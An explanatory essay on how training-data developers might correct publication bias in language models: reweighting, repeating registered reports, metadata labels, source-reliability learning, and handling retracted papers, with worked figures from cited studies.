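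An overall publication rate like this can't be used to correct the proportions, because it gives every study the same weight. It does limit the possible share of all studies that were positive. In the example, 410 of the 1,000 studies were published, 270 of them with positive results. If the 590 unpublished studies were all null, 27% of all studies were positive. If they were all positive, 86% were. Narrowing that range requires publication rates broken down by result, which the TESS studies provide for one programme of survey experiments.

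Weighting also can't recover a type of study that never gets published, since there is no paper to weight. It works almost as badly when the chance of publication is tiny. If only one null result in 1,000 were published, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the 700 null studies would appear. Any null paper that did appear would count as 1,000 studies, regardless of its quality.

Even with the right probabilities, the method assumes that published null results resemble unpublished ones. A null result may have been published because the study was unusually large or contradicted a famous claim, and a weight of five then makes that unusual study count five times.

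Changing a p-hacked paper's weight doesn't correct its result, because the paper still counts as positive. Reweighting can't correct inflated effect sizes either, because a weighted average can't fall below the smallest number in it. In the earlier example of a treatment with a true effect of 0.2 and 50 people per group, every significant positive estimate exceeded 0.39, so no set of weights on those estimates can bring their average down to 0.2.

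Journals publish registered reports whatever the result, so inverse-probability weighting would give a null result a weight close to 1 in a registered report and 5 in an ordinary paper. Giving registered reports extra weight is a different remedy, which relies more on the part of the literature least filtered by result.

### How developers make a document count more

Developers can give a document more weight by repeating it, multiplying the loss on it, or drawing a larger share of the training mixture from its source. Five copies in the same training step have about the same effect as multiplying the loss by five. If the copies are spread over a long training run, the model learns less from the later ones because it has already learned part of the document.

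Ettinger and colleagues included up to seven copies of each web page in Olmo 3's training data, depending on the page's quality score. The score came from a classifier whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The score therefore favoured text that resembled a helpful answer, and a paper that exaggerates an effect can resemble one as closely as any other paper.

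The usual rule of thumb for how much to repeat training data comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which reports that up to about four passes over a whole dataset are nearly as good as fresh text. Later work has found exceptions. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) mentions that Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving for up to 12 passes over synthetic data. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), 3.6 passes over a carefully filtered set of German text gave better results than one pass over more varied text.

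Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that training for ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could produce a better model than one pass over the ten-times-larger dataset it was filtered from. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameter values small. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model, doubling the weight decay raised the average benchmark score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. Training on the same total amount of filtered text without repetition scored 0.550.

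Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline directly. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. They also estimated the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

A model with 32 billion parameters trained on Olmo's 5.93 trillion tokens would get about 185 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives a limit of about nine passes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model used to fit the formula had 361 million parameters.

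The arrangement of the copies matters too. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model the same block of text several times in a row harmed the model far more than showing it once per pass through the training data. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer documents also raised the loss slightly, which is a disadvantage of repeating a small set of trusted papers.

Repeating a small set of data many times can harm the whole model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, took 10% of the training tokens from a repeated pool and varied the pool's size. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for a model with 344 million parameters. That model performed as if it had received two thirds of its training compute. Larger models reached the peak at fewer repeats.

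Small trials can hide these problems. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 120 million tokens of PubMed biomedical abstracts with web text and looked for the best proportions. For their largest model, the best share of web text estimated from a trial with a sixteenth of the training tokens was off by 70 percentage points, because the trial repeated the abstracts far less often than the full run would. Shrinking the set of abstracts in the same proportion as the training run cut the error to 15 points.

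Developers usually choose a data mixture by its benchmark scores or its loss on held-out text. Weighting that corrected for publication bias would raise the loss on ordinary papers, which still contain too many positive results. A developer who tuned the mixture this way could therefore reject a correction that worked.

### How small the trusted share is

Nobody has a complete count of registered reports. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018), in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, found 91 finished ones by February 2018. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, but only partial counts of the articles are available:

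- *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* gives 62 for the journal *PLOS One*.
- Peer Community in Registered Reports, a reviewing service that works independently of journals, listed 257 records in early 2025, some of them plans for unfinished studies.
- JMIR's *Registered Report* page lists 672, under a looser definition that does not strictly require a published plan before data collection.

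SIPS's *Making Registered Reports Discoverable* (2026), a conference session description, explains that registered reports remain hard to identify systematically and that volunteers are building a database of them.

Suppose, generously, that 5,000 registered reports and another 5,000 replication studies exist and that a developer may use them all. The academic PDFs that Ettinger and colleagues collected average about 9,600 tokens each, so 10,000 documents would come to 96 million tokens. Added to Olmo's training mix, they would have these shares:

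| Copies of each document | Tokens | Share of all training text | Share of academic PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 million | 0.0016% | 0.012% |
| 10 | 960 million | 0.016% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.6 billion | 0.16% | 1.2% |

Even a hundred copies of each added document would barely change the overall success rate. Suppose the data support the first hypothesis in 44% of the added documents and 96% of the other PDFs, the rates Scheel and colleagues found in psychology. With a hundred copies of each, the added documents would make up 1.2% of the text and lower the average from 96% to 95.4%. Lowering it to 70% would mean making them half of the text, which would take more than 8,000 copies of each.

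Repeating registered reports in the training data has more effect within a single field. If one paper in a hundred is a registered report, including ten copies of each raises their share to 9% and lowers the average success rate from 95.5% to 91%. A hundred copies would lower it to 70%, but that is far more repetition than the experiments support. Few fields have even one registered report per hundred papers. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* notes that only a tiny portion of journals offer the format so far. Those journals are most common in experimental psychology.

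The 10,000 documents could make up a larger share of the text in a later stage of training, called midtraining. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues midtrained Olmo on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, and they recommend saving small, valuable sources for this stage. Ten copies of the documents would make up about 1% of the midtraining text and about 16% of its academic PDFs, compared with 0.12% of the academic PDFs in pretraining. The model would still have been trained on the uncorrected literature first, and nobody knows how much a late correction of this size would shift its forecasts.

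Developers can also rewrite documents instead of copying them. Ettinger and colleagues had a model turn Wikipedia passages into 4.2 billion tokens of questions and answers, more than the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in their pool. The same technique could produce many different accounts of each replication. It could also introduce errors, since language models tend to broaden claims when they summarise research.

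This would take fairly little compute to test. Ettinger and colleagues judged each candidate source by training a model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion of web text, then comparing the result with a run on web text alone. A developer could replace a small part of the web text with registered reports in one run and with the same amount of ordinary papers in another, then compare the two models' forecasts of registered trials.

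### What a model could learn by mistake

Registered reports differ from ordinary papers in style as well as in success rate. *Does learning more about others impact liking them?* and *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, for example, both came from mass replication work with ethics approval from the University of Hong Kong. They use versions of the same template and share whole sentences about preregistration and review. As with null-result journals, a model trained on a hundred copies of each could learn to predict modest results only after that wording.

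Giving replications too much weight could teach a model to doubt findings in general, because researchers don't choose studies to replicate at random. Suppose 800 of a field's 1,000 findings are sound. Researchers prefer to check doubtful claims, so they replicate 20 of the sound findings and 40 of the unsound ones. Even if every replication gives the right answer, only a third of them succeed. A model that treated this record as typical would estimate that 33% of the field's findings are sound, when the true figure is 80%.

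Inverse-probability weighting could correct this as well. Researchers replicated 20 sound findings, 2.5% of the total, and 40 unsound ones, 20% of the total, so the weighted counts are 20/0.025 = 800 and 40/0.2 = 200. But a developer would need to know how strongly replicators prefer doubtful findings, which is as hard to measure as publication probability. This preference affects SCORE's replications less because the teams worked from a sample of published papers.

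### Labels as an alternative

Labelling gives the model more information about each paper without changing the number of copies in the training data. A developer could label every paper with its type, its replication record and whether a journal has retracted it. In the selection formula, the label becomes part of the setting x, so a model could learn a separate success rate for each type of paper.

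The method has worked with web addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They computed the loss only on the document's text, so the model learned to use the name without learning to produce it. For the last 10% of training, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

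A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Replacing the website names with meaningless codes worked too, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A code for registered reports might therefore work even if the term itself never appeared in the training data.

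Labels can also change answers when someone adds them to a question. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common knowledge when the questions followed the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% when they followed the address of the message board 4chan. Similarly, adding a "registered report" label to the description of a planned trial might lower a model's forecast of its chance of success. Without the label, the model could fall back on the success rate of the literature as a whole, so labelling the corpus doesn't by itself correct the default answer.

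Experiments differ on which labels are useful. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topics did not. Topic labels still helped steer what the model wrote. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained, which is a reason to prefer a detailed replication record to a simple "reliable" badge.

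Training with labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text in a prompt when the prompt was short. A one-line question about whether a drug will work is such a prompt. When Gao and colleagues kept the website names to the end of training, the model's score on hard science questions asked without those names fell from 42.7% to 28.8%.

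Someone also has to label the papers. Databases of retractions exist, and the open-research group FORRT maintains a database of replications. As of 2025, teams were still working to add registered-report status to the standard records that accompany articles (SIPS, 2025).

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A reliability label helps only if a model learns more from documents that carry it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training produces this behaviour. They replaced the names of famous people with random codes, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements of who each code stood for, along with questions and answers about the codes. Each statement began with one of two random tags, one used only for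 statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that contradicted them.

Next, they trained the model on statements about new codes, this time without questions or answers. The model learned more from the new statements that carried the reliable tag, although nothing in this second stage showed which tag was reliable. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

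In *Taken out of context* (2023), models likewise followed the more accurate of two invented news sources when their descriptions of a chatbot conflicted.

Both experiments gave the models plenty of evidence about which source was right. A scientific corpus contains much less, because most studies have not been replicated and few other documents confirm or contradict their findings. The gap that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found also shrank when the tags were less reliable. A model might therefore learn little about the reliability of registered reports from their labels alone.

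Language models may already give too much weight to research papers. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) presented models with false information in four styles. The models' answers were least accurate when the information was written like a research paper and most accurate when it was written like a Twitter post. These were early models, but the result suggests that a retracted paper's format makes it particularly persuasive to them.

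*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes two ways a model can fail here. It can misjudge a source's reliability, or judge it correctly but not use that judgement. Labels mainly address the misjudgement. A single rating per source also has limits, because a source can be right about one claim and wrong about another. For example, a registered report may have a reliable main result and a speculative discussion.

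### Documents marked as false

A retraction label is meant to let a model learn from a document without believing it, and there is some evidence that this is hard. The LessWrong user gabeorosan trained models on false documents with different warnings attached. The plain warning "The document below is false" had little effect, and the models still mostly believed the false claims. They believed them significantly less when the text attributed the document to a known fiction writer, or when a credible expert denied its claims.

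This is one person's forum post and it gives no figures, but it raises a doubt about the more encouraging results for labels on retracted papers and corrected laws. In those tests the label was in the prompt, whereas a label in the training text has to affect the model's answers months later, when the document is no longer there.

gabeorosan suspected beforehand that warnings work better when they resemble text the model has seen before. If so, a journal's signed notice explaining what was wrong with a paper may do more good than a "retracted" tag. Nobody appears to have compared the two.

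### Removing, labelling or pairing retracted papers

Removing retracted papers would barely shrink a developer's training data. The Retraction Watch Database has well over 50,000 entries, according to *Dead Science Walking*. At 9,600 tokens each, 50,000 papers would make up about 0.008% of Olmo's training mix. But the news stories, reviews and later papers that repeat the findings would remain, and few of them mention the retraction.

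Removing retracted papers from training data can also remove the knowledge that they were retracted. A filter that deletes every document with "retracted" in its title will delete the retraction notices too. A user may still upload an old copy of a retracted paper or ask about its claim, and the model would have no record of the problem. The models that Thelwall tested already answered "not retracted" for most retracted papers, and this filtering would make that answer more likely. A developer who removes the papers should therefore keep the notices.

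Labelling a retracted paper keeps both the paper and its status in the training data, but the position of the label matters. If a developer copied the method of Gao and colleagues exactly, the loss would skip the label, so the model would not be trained to state that the paper had been retracted. If the final stage, which has no labels, included retracted papers, the model would also train on them as ordinary papers.

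A label at the end of the document avoids the first of these problems if the loss includes the label, because the model then has to predict the paper's status from its text. *Beyond URLs* found that adding other kinds of information in this way can also speed up training. But so few papers are retracted that a model could keep its loss low by always predicting "not retracted", so a developer might need to repeat the retracted examples.

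Pairing puts the paper and its retraction notice in a single document, so the model trains on the claim together with the reasons for withdrawing it. This is more informative than a tag, because the reason for a retraction affects how much to doubt the finding. The notice is also the kind of credible denial that worked better in gabeorosan's experiments.

The wording of the notice may affect what the model remembers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models learned what a code stood for only when the code came before the name. This fits earlier evidence that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A notice that names the paper before giving its status should therefore be more useful when someone asks the model about that paper.

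Standard data cleaning could remove some of these labels. The system that Ettinger and colleagues used on web pages removed most copies of any repeated passage of 500 bytes or more. A long standard warning on every retracted paper could therefore disappear from most of them, while a warning that was short or specific to each paper would survive. Another cleaning step could help, because when the system found several nearly identical web pages, it kept the most recently collected one, which is more likely to carry a retraction mark.

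*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that could be used to compare these treatments:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, would score 0.95. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the test needs topics where retracted papers are common. An answer with no citations gets a perfect score under the proposal, even if it repeats a retracted finding from memory, so a fair comparison would also have to check the claims themselves.
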